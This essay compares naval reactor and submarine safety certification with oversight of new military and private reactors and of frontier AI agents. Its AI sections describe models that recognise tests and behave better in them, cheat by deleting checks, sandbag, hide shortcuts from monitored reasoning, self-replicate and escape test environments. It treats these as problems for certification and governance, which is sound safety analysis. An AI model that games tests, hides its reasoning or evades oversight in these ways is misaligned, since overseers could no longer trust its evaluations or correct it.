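The blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers in April 2010 and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Leveson recommended SUBSAFE to a Senate committee the following year as an example of how to manage such risks. The presidential commission on the spill preferred INPO as a model and proposed a self-policing body for the oil industry, backed by a stronger government regulator.

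The government separated safety enforcement from the leasing of oil fields in 2011, which removed one conflict of interest. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute, its own lobbying organisation, although the commission had warned against placing such a body in a lobby. No rule required anything like a SUBSAFE certificate before drilling. Offshore drilling is therefore evidence that people admired the naval and nuclear models, but not of whether either would have worked there.

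### Reactors without a commercial licence

The newest case again involves reactors. In the United States, the NRC can approve reactors for commercial use, the Energy Department for research, and the Defense Department for military use (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The exemptions from NRC licensing are narrow and had long been dormant, according to *Beyond the NRC* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. Since 2025 the government has been using them to approve privately built reactors.

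In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to aim for at least three new test reactors by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. The resulting Reactor Pilot Program took on 11 projects. The Army then started its own programme, Janus, to power military bases. In August 2026 the Army committed about $2.2 billion to five companies for 20 prototypes at five bases, according to Breaking Defense's *5 key questions the Army is still working out* (2026).

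Some supporters of Army reactors cite the Navy. An appendix to the National Academies' *Powering the U.S. Army of the Future* (2021) calls the Naval Reactors model "well worth following" and suggests a similar joint structure with the Energy Department. It recommends relaxing some requirements for simpler and safer designs, but only with heavy peer review. It also says it is hard to imagine much less training than the Navy gives. The Navy's training for enlisted sailors includes six months of nuclear instruction and six months working on a real reactor on land.

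The Army's draft rules go further in the same direction. *Army Reactor Program Regulatory Bases Supporting Army Regulation 50–7* (McDowell, Cabe and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Army adapted Navy regulations for its small reactors on land, especially those on safety, security, personnel and maintenance. Personnel must have the courage to stop unsafe work regardless of rank, and an Army Reactor Office is supposed to provide independent oversight. The section on running a plant draws directly on the Energy Department's current order on the conduct of operations, which succeeded the one issued under Watkins. Naval habits have therefore reached the Army both directly, from Navy regulations, and indirectly, through the commercial industry and the Energy Department.

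Copying the text of a rule does not copy the organisation that enforces it. McDowell and colleagues describe the Army programme as one for plants that the government owns and operates, but the Janus contracts, which came later, give both roles to companies. The same document's short history of the Army's reactors names five early plants and omits SL-1, the one that killed three men. The main differences from the Navy's arrangements are these:

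| Feature | Naval Reactors | Energy Department pilot | Army's Janus programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | Government and Navy crews | Private companies | Private companies |
| Safety approval | Naval Reactors, with invited NRC reviews | Energy Department, with the NRC consulted | The Army |
| Designs | One main type, water-cooled | 11 projects | Several, from five companies |
| Payment | Costs plus a fixed fee | Mostly the companies' own money | Payments at milestones |
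| Target date | Set by each ship's schedule | Three reactors by 4 July 2026 | First reactor by autumn 2028 |

The method of payment may matter most. The Navy's laboratories earn nothing extra by finishing early, but Janus pays companies as they reach agreed stages. The Army took this approach from a NASA programme that helped private firms develop cargo spacecraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Janus Program for next-generation nuclear energy*. Paying by stage is a reasonable way to avoid paying for failure, but it gives a company a financial reason to declare a stage complete when its engineers have doubts.

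An older rule gives Army reactors some outside scrutiny. In September 1961, eight months after the SL-1 accident, President Kennedy made the Defense Department responsible for the safety of its own reactors but required it to take advice from the Atomic Energy Commission. Disagreements they could not settle would go to the president. A 1967 agreement gave the commission the Army's safety analyses and allowed inspections on terms acceptable to both sides. According to McDowell and colleagues, the Army and the NRC confirmed in 2022 that the agreement still applies, with the Energy Department in the Atomic Energy Commission's place. The outside advice would therefore come from a department that is itself trying to get new reactors running quickly.

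The military exemption is also legally limited to reactors "for military purposes", and Pillsbury, another law firm, has asked whether the Army could sell power from one to the public grid or a nearby data centre. A reactor that supplies power beyond the base is less comparable to one on a submarine.

### The critics' reply and the first results

Critics have mostly attacked the speed and secrecy of the approvals and have not discussed the Navy. NPR (2025) reported that the NRC was only consulting on the pilot programme, and that the Energy Department's nuclear office had asked universities for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews. Naval Reactors had about 300 engineers at its headquarters in 2003, many with long careers in naval reactors. An office that needs volunteers may struggle to question 11 unfamiliar designs as thoroughly.

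The department also rewrote its safety orders for the programme. NPR (2026) reported that an official had described the result in advance as a "streamlined set of requirements". The department gave the new rules to the ten companies involved, but the public did not know they existed until NPR obtained copies. The department published them in February 2026, after a freedom of information request. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* accused the department of having "taken a sledgehammer to the basic principles" of nuclear regulation and of acting in secret.

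The complaint about secrecy would apply to Naval Reactors too, since it keeps much of its work classified. But the Navy is hiding its designs from foreign navies, and it invites the NRC's experts to review them in private. The Energy Department's reason for keeping safety rules for commercial designs from the public is less clear, because there was no obvious adversary to protect them from.

Guerra and Khlaaf object more generally that governments are using national security and an alleged AI race to justify making nuclear regulators less independent. If they are right, a security mission could harm accident safety even when officials know the danger, because they would accept a higher risk of a reactor accident in order to build faster. The original argument against security agencies, that they look only for enemies, doesn't cover this case.

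Supporters reasonably reply that the new reactors pose a smaller hazard. Most are much smaller than a commercial plant, so they contain less radioactive material and produce less heat after shutdown. The Janus companies also plan to use fuel made of tiny coated particles designed to hold in fission products at high temperatures. Lighter rules can be appropriate if someone competent has checked that the danger is smaller.

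The pilot programme met its deadline. Antares, a start-up, brought the first reactor to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, at Idaho National Laboratory on 4 June (U.S. Army, 2026). Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Red, white and glowing blue* that Valar Atomics followed two weeks later with a reactor in a tentlike building in the Utah desert. The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated a fourth reactor before the July deadline.

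These tests provide little evidence about accident safety. Antares and Aalo, the fourth company, ran theirs at zero power, so the reactors sustained a chain reaction while producing almost no heat. Such a test checks the physics of the core, but it creates few fission products and hardly tests the cooling. Fuller operation has only just begun. On 12 November the department cleared a test reactor in Texas for unrestricted use, less than four months after its first criticality, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). Even if all 20 Janus reactors ran without an accident, they would need about 380 years to match the operating experience behind the Navy's record.

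The approvals may influence commercial reactors well before then. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from the Energy Department and the military (Patel 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Two anti-nuclear groups, Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), had argued that the proposed version was inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act and other laws. Jeff Waksman, the Army's senior energy official, told reporters that an Army licence would not automatically lead to an NRC licence. The NRC could still do its own careful review, but it would rely partly on evidence gathered under another agency's rules.

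Waksman also sees a very real chance that one or more of the Janus companies will fail. A company running out of money will badly want its next milestone payment, and the Army's regulators will have to be willing to refuse approval even if that puts the company out of business and leaves a base without its reactor.

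## Whether AI hazards can be specified and tested in the same way

An official who refuses to certify a submarine can cite a written requirement and a test that the boat failed. To refuse an AI model on the same grounds, the official would need a requirement precise enough for a model to fail and a test that people could trust. Engineers have both for a pipe joint, but for frontier AI they have them only for some parts of the problem, not for the model's own behaviour.

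### Two theories of dangerous systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. His book *Normal Accidents* places dangerous technologies on two scales. Interactive complexity is how far the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Coupling is how fast trouble in one part spreads to the rest. Perrow argued that in a system high on both scales, small faults will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

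Perrow did not expect extra safety devices to solve the problem, because each one makes the system more complex. In 1966, some fuel melted at Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan, after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

The Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers thought some organisations had escaped this fate. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarises a 1991 paper on this by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini. Air traffic control, carrier flight operations and a Californian power grid all looked dangerous on Perrow's scales, yet they failed far less often than theory predicted. La Porte and Consolini described organisations with constant training, plenty of backup, agreement about goals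 and people who know "almost everything technical" about their work.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued from that remark that if people know nearly everything about how a system behaves, it isn't complex in Perrow's sense, so its good record cannot refute him. The examples are also loosely coupled, since air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and a carrier in peacetime can postpone its flying in bad weather. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) had made similar criticisms of both theories in *Organization Studies*.

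They contrast this with the space shuttle, which had more than 3,000 waivers outstanding and some 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it. After two decades of work on the falling foam, NASA still did not fully understand it. An organisation in that position cannot simply copy the habits of one that understands its equipment.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered hardly any remedy except redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the machine or loosen the coupling, and they can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Leveson holds up SUBSAFE as a model, but her argument implies that the Navy's methods depend on knowledge that other organisations may not have.

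### Where submarines and frontier AI fall

NASA (2002) described both submarines and spacecraft as "complex, tightly coupled systems". Thresher was tightly coupled. In both accounts of its loss, trouble spread within minutes to the electrical supply, the reactor and the propulsion, and the ballast system also failed. But engineers can still understand an accident that unfolds quickly.

The Navy's engineers understand their submarines largely because they have changed them slowly. NASA reported that by 2003 Naval Reactors had developed 27 reactor plant designs, and that its technical requirements drew on 5,400 reactor-years of operation. The specification for each new class of submarine starts from those of earlier classes. American designers innovated less radically than Soviet ones, partly because power was more widely spread in the American system, according to Oxford University Press (2014).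 After Thresher, the Navy also added the emergency ballast system, which made one failure less likely to lead quickly to another. In peacetime, it can also keep a submarine in port if its safety is in doubt.

Submarines are therefore tightly coupled at depth, but they are much better understood than Perrow's worst cases. Thresher was less well understood than most submarines because it was the first of a class that could dive much deeper than earlier ones.

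Frontier AI, by contrast, is poorly understood. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) compared it with aircraft controls and other safety-critical systems. They wrote that engineers lack a detailed understanding of how a learned model works, and that the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where people will use it. The developer chooses the training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody can read those numbers as a programmer reads code.

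How tightly coupled an AI system is depends largely on how people use it. A person who reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it has time to catch a mistake. An agent that holds passwords and runs commands overnight gives people much less time, and a thousand copies of it can make the same mistake. A developer could loosen the coupling by requiring approval for each step, but agents would then lose much of the speed that makes them useful.

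On this comparison, a frontier model is more like the shuttle than a submarine. However, the Navy has certified one kind of system that falls between pipes and AI in how hard it is to judge.

### The Navy's steering computers

Seawolf- and Virginia-class submarines use fly-by-wire, in which a computer relays the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, the fins that turn and tilt the boat. Control surfaces that jam at high speed can drive a submarine towards its crush depth, so a software error could sink a boat even if every weld was sound. Sullivan cited fly-by-wire to Congress as an example of the new technology to which SUBSAFE had to adapt.

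Lala and Harper described Seawolf's computer in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* in 1994, while engineers were still designing it. Its four channels run the same software on the same kind of hardware. A broken channel may send different values to the others, and with only three channels the two healthy ones cannot always work out which one is broken. A system needs at least 3f + 1 channels to tolerate f faults of this kind, so one fault requires four. Three would be enough if a broken channel always sent the same wrong answer to every other channel.

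Four channels protect the boat against a random hardware fault but not against a software error, because the error would affect all four at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The space shuttle carried a fifth computer with independently written software to guard against it.

Testing alone can't rule out such mistakes either. According to Lala and Harper, the acceptable chance of failure for computers like these ranges from about one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion per hour, depending on the application. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, or about three and a half years. For one in a billion, it takes about 340,000 years. Engineers therefore rely mainly on mathematical models, simulations and proofs, and use test results to support them.

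The Navy created a separate certification programme for these systems. NAVSEA's *Engineering and Technical Oversight* (2019) explains that it extends the traditional certification to the software and the electronics that run it. Its purpose, about as narrow as SUBSAFE's, is to give maximum reasonable assurance that the steering system will not cause an accident or prevent the boat from recovering after flooding or a jammed control surface. The programme applies to the original design and to every later change. Much of the paperwork would be familiar to a steel supplier. Navy contracts require inspection of every part in a lot and do not allow certificates that contain hedges such as "to the best of our knowledge".

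No American submarine has sunk because of its steering software, but this is weak evidence because the two classes are fairly new and neither has many boats. NASA's visitors praised Naval Reactors' methods, but in 2003 they left software for a later discussion with the office, so their praise is little evidence of how well those methods work on computers.

Steering is still a manageable problem. Engineers can state in a few pages what the system must do, and they know how a submarine moves through water. Programmers wrote each line of the software, so other programmers can review it. The software also stays the same until someone changes it. A frontier model also stays the same once its developer stops training it, but it lacks the other advantages.

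### A draft certificate for an AI agent

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model as a software agent on its own network. A SUBSAFE-style certificate would begin with one hazard, for example that the agent acts outside its task and nobody notices in time to undo the damage. Addressing this hazard would involve both prevention and recovery, the two parts of SUBSAFE's purpose. The certificate would not cover bias, false answers or misuse by criminals, which would need their own programmes, just as fire and weapons do on a submarine.

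| Step | Draft text | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent acts outside its task, and nobody notices in time to undo the damage | Yes |
| Boundary | The model, its tools, passwords and network, and the software that monitors it | Yes, but only around the model as a whole |
| Access requirements | No connection to unlisted machines and no changes to the monitoring records | Yes |
| Conduct requirement | The agent keeps to the intent of its instructions | No, because there is no exact standard |
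| Identity | The installed model is the one that passed the tests | Yes, better than for steel |
| Production records | Signed records of the training data, each training run and each change | Partly, because they predict behaviour poorly |
| Behaviour tests | No breach in 300,000 trial tasks | No, if the model can recognise a trial |
| Recovery | Staff can stop the agent and restore the systems within a set time | Yes, for damage that can be undone |
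| Certifying official | A named official hears any dissent, then signs or refuses | Yes, if the official is free to refuse |

Someone has to choose the hazard, and a poor choice would undermine the specification and testing based on it. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul for concentrating on catastrophes started by malicious users. They want hazard lists to include faults in the system itself, such as invented answers. Since companies made these commitments, security agencies are not the only organisations that tend to look for an adversary.

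The certification boundary for an AI agent has to include the setting where it works. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself, because a program that is harmless in one machine can be deadly in another. An AI certificate would likewise apply to one model in one job, which is awkward for companies that sell a single model for almost any purpose. The Navy also marks the valves that keep water out of a submarine, but nobody can yet mark the parts of a model that keep it to its task.

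Requirements are where well-run engineering most often fails. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system should do there.
3. Find the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements to deal with them.
5. Check that the requirements cover all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the specification and the safety requirements.
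8. Bring everything together in an overall argument that the system is safe.

They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the software, and that the failures begin with the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software relied on one sensor, and the requirements did not deal properly with a fault in that sensor. For AI of any kind, the sixth and seventh steps are difficult because engineers don't know enough about how a model works. For a general-purpose model, the first five are difficult too, because its developer doesn't know the application. The draft certificate avoids much of the difficulty with the first five steps by fixing the application in advance.

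A specification of AI hazards has to describe good conduct, which is difficult. An AI agent told to make a faulty program pass its checks could repair the program or delete the checks. A rule against deleting checks would still allow other tricks, such as writing a program that works only when it detects a check. A human colleague would understand that all such tricks are cheating, but no one has written a standard that rules them out as exactly as a drawing specifies the thickness of a pipe.

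Some of the draft works better for AI than for steel. Copies of a model are identical, unlike castings from the same batch, which can differ, and a short digital fingerprint will reveal any change to a copy. The developer can also run the same model through thousands of trials, which nobody can do with a hull.

Production records are less useful for AI than for submarines. In SUBSAFE, the records of design, material and fabrication make it likely that a joint will hold, and the pressure test confirms it. A developer's records show what went into a model, but they are a poor guide to how it will behave. Assurance therefore depends almost entirely on tests, and the Navy learned from Thresher's suspect joints that this is risky.

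Passing all 300,000 trials would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent breaks its instructions in fewer than one task in 100,000. If the company's agents carried out a million tasks a day, they could still break their instructions up to ten times daily. The estimated failure rate holds only if the trials resemble real work.

### Certifying the guard

The draft is strongest where it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simple, separate mechanisms that keep a system within limits known to be safe. A guard can protect a reactor core using a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, even if nobody has modelled every detail inside it. The equivalent for an agent would be ordinary software that blocks every connection to an unlisted machine, whatever reason the model gives.

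Programmers can write and review a guard like this much as they do a steering computer, so the Navy's experience is more relevant to the guard than to the model. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the corporate and national safety frameworks they examined do not mention such methods. The frameworks rely on weaker tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

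A guard can easily block a connection, but it cannot detect a deliberate flaw in 10,000 lines of useful-looking code. The developer could ask a second copy of the model to check the code, but the copy might miss the same flaw, just as four identical steering channels would share a software error. Perrow would add that each new guard is another part that can fail unexpectedly.

It would be easier to certify a hiring system against bias than an AI agent against misalignment. A hiring system does one job, and its decisions are easy to count. Since 1978, American regulators have used a rule of thumb that a hiring method needs scrutiny if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. An inspector could apply that rule to the system's decisions about real applicants, without relying on staged tests. The certificate would therefore suit hiring bias, a domestic harm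 that security agencies have little reason to care about, better than it suits misalignment.

### When a model can recognise its test

Certifying steel relies on the metal behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, as a notched bar does when it absorbs the same energy before breaking. Elaine Thomas falsified test results at the Bradken foundry for decades, but she could not change the steel's toughness, so an honest retest would have exposed her.

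Retesting an AI model honestly may not be enough. Details such as an oddly named file or an overly convenient chance to misbehave may reveal that it is a test, and the model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. The certificate would then be misleading even if every inspector were honest and every recorded number correct.

Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that recognised the official emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had put the software in deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and there would be no particular line of code to find.

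Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 99 per cent of trials as tests and follows its instructions in those. On average, only one trial in 10,000 will show a breach, and there is about a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 trials will show none.

If the model recognises a share q of the trials as tests, its true rate of breaches may be 1/(1 − q) times the rate in the trials. If q is 99 per cent, the 300,000 clean trials in the draft certificate would support a limit of only one breach in 1,000 tasks, instead of one in 100,000. If q is 100 per cent, they would support no limit. An official would need a reliable estimate of q before signing, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce one.

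A model can also exploit flaws in a test without detecting that it is being tested. Training rewards high scores, so if the scoring is imperfect, the model can learn behaviour that scores well but is not what the developers intended. Developers could make the problem worse by training on the test they use for certification.

### What a test result can support

Tests can still find enough wrong with a model to justify stopping its release. If examiners caught a new model deceiving them and going beyond its authorised tasks, and the developer shelved it, the developer would in effect have refused the certificate because of the hazard that the draft names.

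A model that misbehaves in a test of this kind has shown a real fault, but one that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. Today's tests would therefore give better grounds for refusing a model than for approving one.

Tests can also help a buyer choose between models. If one agent cheats in 1 per cent of its trial runs and another cheats in 50 per cent, a buyer should not ignore a difference that large.

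It is much harder to certify the first agent on the basis of the 1 per cent. The low rate might mean that this agent is more honest, or that it is better at spotting trials, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which. The variety of the trials also matters. If the examiners ran 25 scenarios many times each, an agent that never cheated could still be prone to cheat in about one kind of situation in nine, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations it might meet.

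A developer could also make the evidence unreliable by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and supervisors can read it for signs of trouble. If the developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. In the second case, supervisors would see fewer signs of trouble even though the model behaved no better.

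This resembles what happens when managers punish workers for the mistakes they report, which Portsmouth shipyard's agreement with its union ruled out.

Production records would be useful in such a case, because anyone who saw a record of the penalty would know that the written reasoning was no longer reliable evidence. From the test results alone, they might accept the fall in mentioned shortcuts as progress. SUBSAFE's re-entry records are useful to later inspectors for the same reason.

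The speed of AI progress is a further difficulty. SUBSAFE's functional audits take place every two years, which suits a fleet that changes slowly. AI developers release new models much more often, so an audit of a developer's methods could be out of date well before the next one.

A certificate for one fixed model would not go out of date so quickly, because the model doesn't change. But the tests would, because examiners design them with existing models in mind. Evidence that a model is too weak to do harm would lose the most value. Once models can do work that takes a skilled person several days, examiners need longer trials and more expert judges, and no one can still defend a model by arguing that it could not do the harmful task.

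### Arguments for and against AI safety cases

Some engineers want developers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy instead checks whether a submarine meets each written requirement. With a safety case, the developer decides what has to be shown and must persuade a reviewer. This approach seems to suit AI, because nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements for it.

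The use of safety cases for AI has spread quickly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety frameworks, and that the British AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, favour a strict version in which the argument must withstand every serious doubt. They value it partly because it gives outsiders something definite to challenge. A safety case has to include the reasons for thinking that test scores are sufficient evidence of safety, which a table of scores omits.

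Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that AI researchers use the term without enough of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. Many AI safety cases rely mainly on tests done at release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. One published AI example uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber-attack, with no argument connecting the two.

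Their criticism fits the draft certificate well because its weakest step relies on behaviour at the end of production. Their worked example includes deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A through-life case would cover what the developer did during training to make that less likely, as well as whether tests found any sign of it. But starting earlier doesn't supply the missing theory of how training produces behaviour. Without it, AI developers are much less able to calculate the effect of a change in training than aircraft designers are to calculate the effect of a thicker wing spar.

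Other critics doubt safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that they have bad effects on how people think and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. The worry is reasonable, because someone whose job is to show that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, though they accept that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made.

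An RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Contractors had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and that people had begun the work assuming the Nimrod was already safe. The Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years, so an AI developer with a much less familiar product could easily do worse.

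One proposed remedy is to have someone else write a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, for the reviewer to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections concern the idea's history and don't show that a second document would fail. Naval Reactors requires written dissents and has one laboratory review the other's designs for much the same reason.

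AI researchers also disagree about whether a safety case should cover the developer's own organisation. According to Feakins and colleagues, one research agenda for AI safety cases implies that arguments from a company's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They think the opposite, because the harder it is to see inside a model, the more its safety depends on careful people around it. If a company penalised a model's written reasoning by mistake, for example, the reasoning could mislead a reviewer unless people at the company noticed the mistake, recorded it and were willing to tell others.

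## Whether a security agency overseeing AI would have the same powers and incentives

The Navy can demand careful work on a submarine because it owns the boat, employs the crew and pays the shipyards. No government has that kind of control over a frontier AI company. Five other conditions help explain the Navy's record: it can stop work, its experts stay for decades, its laboratories don't compete for customers, its crews share the danger, and a serious accident also ruins the mission. AI oversight at the end of 2026 meets few of these conditions. Its history is short, but it is the most direct evidence on whether officials responsible for security ignore misalignment.

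### The bodies that test frontier AI

Britain's AI Security Institute can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and with attracting good technical staff for less than companies pay, but they warn that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, reports of incidents, or any action when officials and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's use.

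In October, British ministers proposed a partial remedy, a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It would be hard to enforce abroad because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and in practice Britain could threaten little except their British business.

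The American centre is weaker still. It has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been standing in since. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

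If each employee costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million will pay for 33 people. The British institute, with about $80 million, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. Naval Reactors had 380 people at its headquarters alone in 2003, and it now receives roughly $2 billion a year from the Energy Department. Most of that money pays for research and facilities, so the budgets are not directly comparable. But Naval Reactors has enough engineers to question a contractor's analysis line by line, while an office of 33 people could do that for very few models.

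Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines the testing role of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities, such as the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other partners. The order gives officials no power to require a licence.

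The White House had finalised the testing framework by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). More than a month later, the framework was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Another intelligence official now coordinates AI policy across the government. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the Director of National Intelligence would lead a new task force whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Trump's description of its job first lists ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The description also includes protecting Americans' interests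 but does not mention accidents.

### What they have done about misalignment

In April 2025, two months after the renaming, the British institute's researchers published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. They must have started most of this work before the renaming, so it is weak evidence about the new remit. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend.

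In December 2025 its researchers and outside colleagues published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study of models that hide their abilities. One team trained models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones did. The study is misalignment research, and it came out ten months after ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in the body's name.

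British ministers have since given an intelligence body some of this work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions the risk of losing control of AI, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight and endanger services such as hospitals and utilities. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, is working with the AI Security Institute on how to respond when AI agents cause incidents. The government also plans to look at how people could report near misses, since Naval Reactors already uses such reports to find small faults. Nobody yet knows how well the two bodies will carry out these plans, but the plans show security officials taking on a hazard that may not come from an enemy.

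The American record fits the critics' view better. The centre's best-known publication, a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dealt mainly with performance, security flaws and political censorship. The centre also published a research note on agents that cheat in tests, which is a form of misalignment. It has since stopped publishing its findings, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The security remit may have narrowed its work, but a small budget and the lack of a permanent director could equally explain why it stopped publishing.

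The NSA's part in the new framework is the strongest evidence for the critics. The order calls for tests of whether a model could break into a computer, but not of whether it would do so without instructions. Stanciuc noted that the framework arrived weeks after rogue agents had breached several companies. The breaches can't have prompted the framework, because Trump had set its subject and a 60-day deadline in June. But the finished framework was still about hacking ability, even though officials had just seen agents break in unprompted.

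The order's section on crime has the same limitation. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into a computer. When an agent breaks in on its own initiative, there may be no such person to prosecute.

The two governments' instructions explain the difference between the countries better than a security remit does, because both countries have one. British ministers named loss of control as a danger, while Trump's order named cyber capabilities. Similarly, Naval Reactors' executive order makes accident safety a duty. A security agency will probably work on misalignment if its orders include the subject, and may well neglect it otherwise.

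### Ownership and the power to stop

| Condition | The Navy | AI oversight at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the hazard | Designer, customer, operator and regulator | Private companies own and run the models |
| Power to stop work | The director, or any of three SUBSAFE parties | Neither institute has it, nor does the NSA |
| Experts who stay | Eight-year director, many long careers | A three-year-old institute and a centre with no permanent head |
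| Freedom from competition | Ships have deadlines, but no commercial rivals | Companies compete, and so do countries |
| Operators share the danger | The crew lives beside the reactor | The risk is spread across the public |
| Failure ruins the mission | A lost submarine cannot fight | True of some failures, such as break-ins |

The Navy owns its reactors, so it can order design changes and pays for them, while an AI overseer can only comment on someone else's product. Hatz found that critics of the nuclear comparison often make this point, since private companies develop AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that nuclear-style governance could suit AI that threatens broad harm, needs large resources, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Training a frontier model partly fits this description, because it takes large data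 centres that are hard to hide.

The Navy's approach fits a finished model much less well because the model is a file that people can copy. Some developers publish these files as open-weight models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that such models are difficult to control after release. Once thousands of people have downloaded a file, nobody can call it back the way the Navy can call a submarine back to port if it finds a bad weld.

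The agency has no power to stop work even where a model stays on its developer's own computers. An earlier draft of Trump's order asked for 90 days of access before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Industry representatives argued that this would slow down their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The final order asks for no more than 30 days. After that, the developer can release the model regardless of what the agency has found.

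An inspection just before release is also too late to prevent some accidents. The committee noted that agents had already broken out of test environments and reached government systems, and it listed weak controls on training and internal use as one of its ten gaps. An AI overseer would need power like the Naval Reactors director's over a reactor's first start-up, so that companies would need permission to run a powerful new model even on their own networks.

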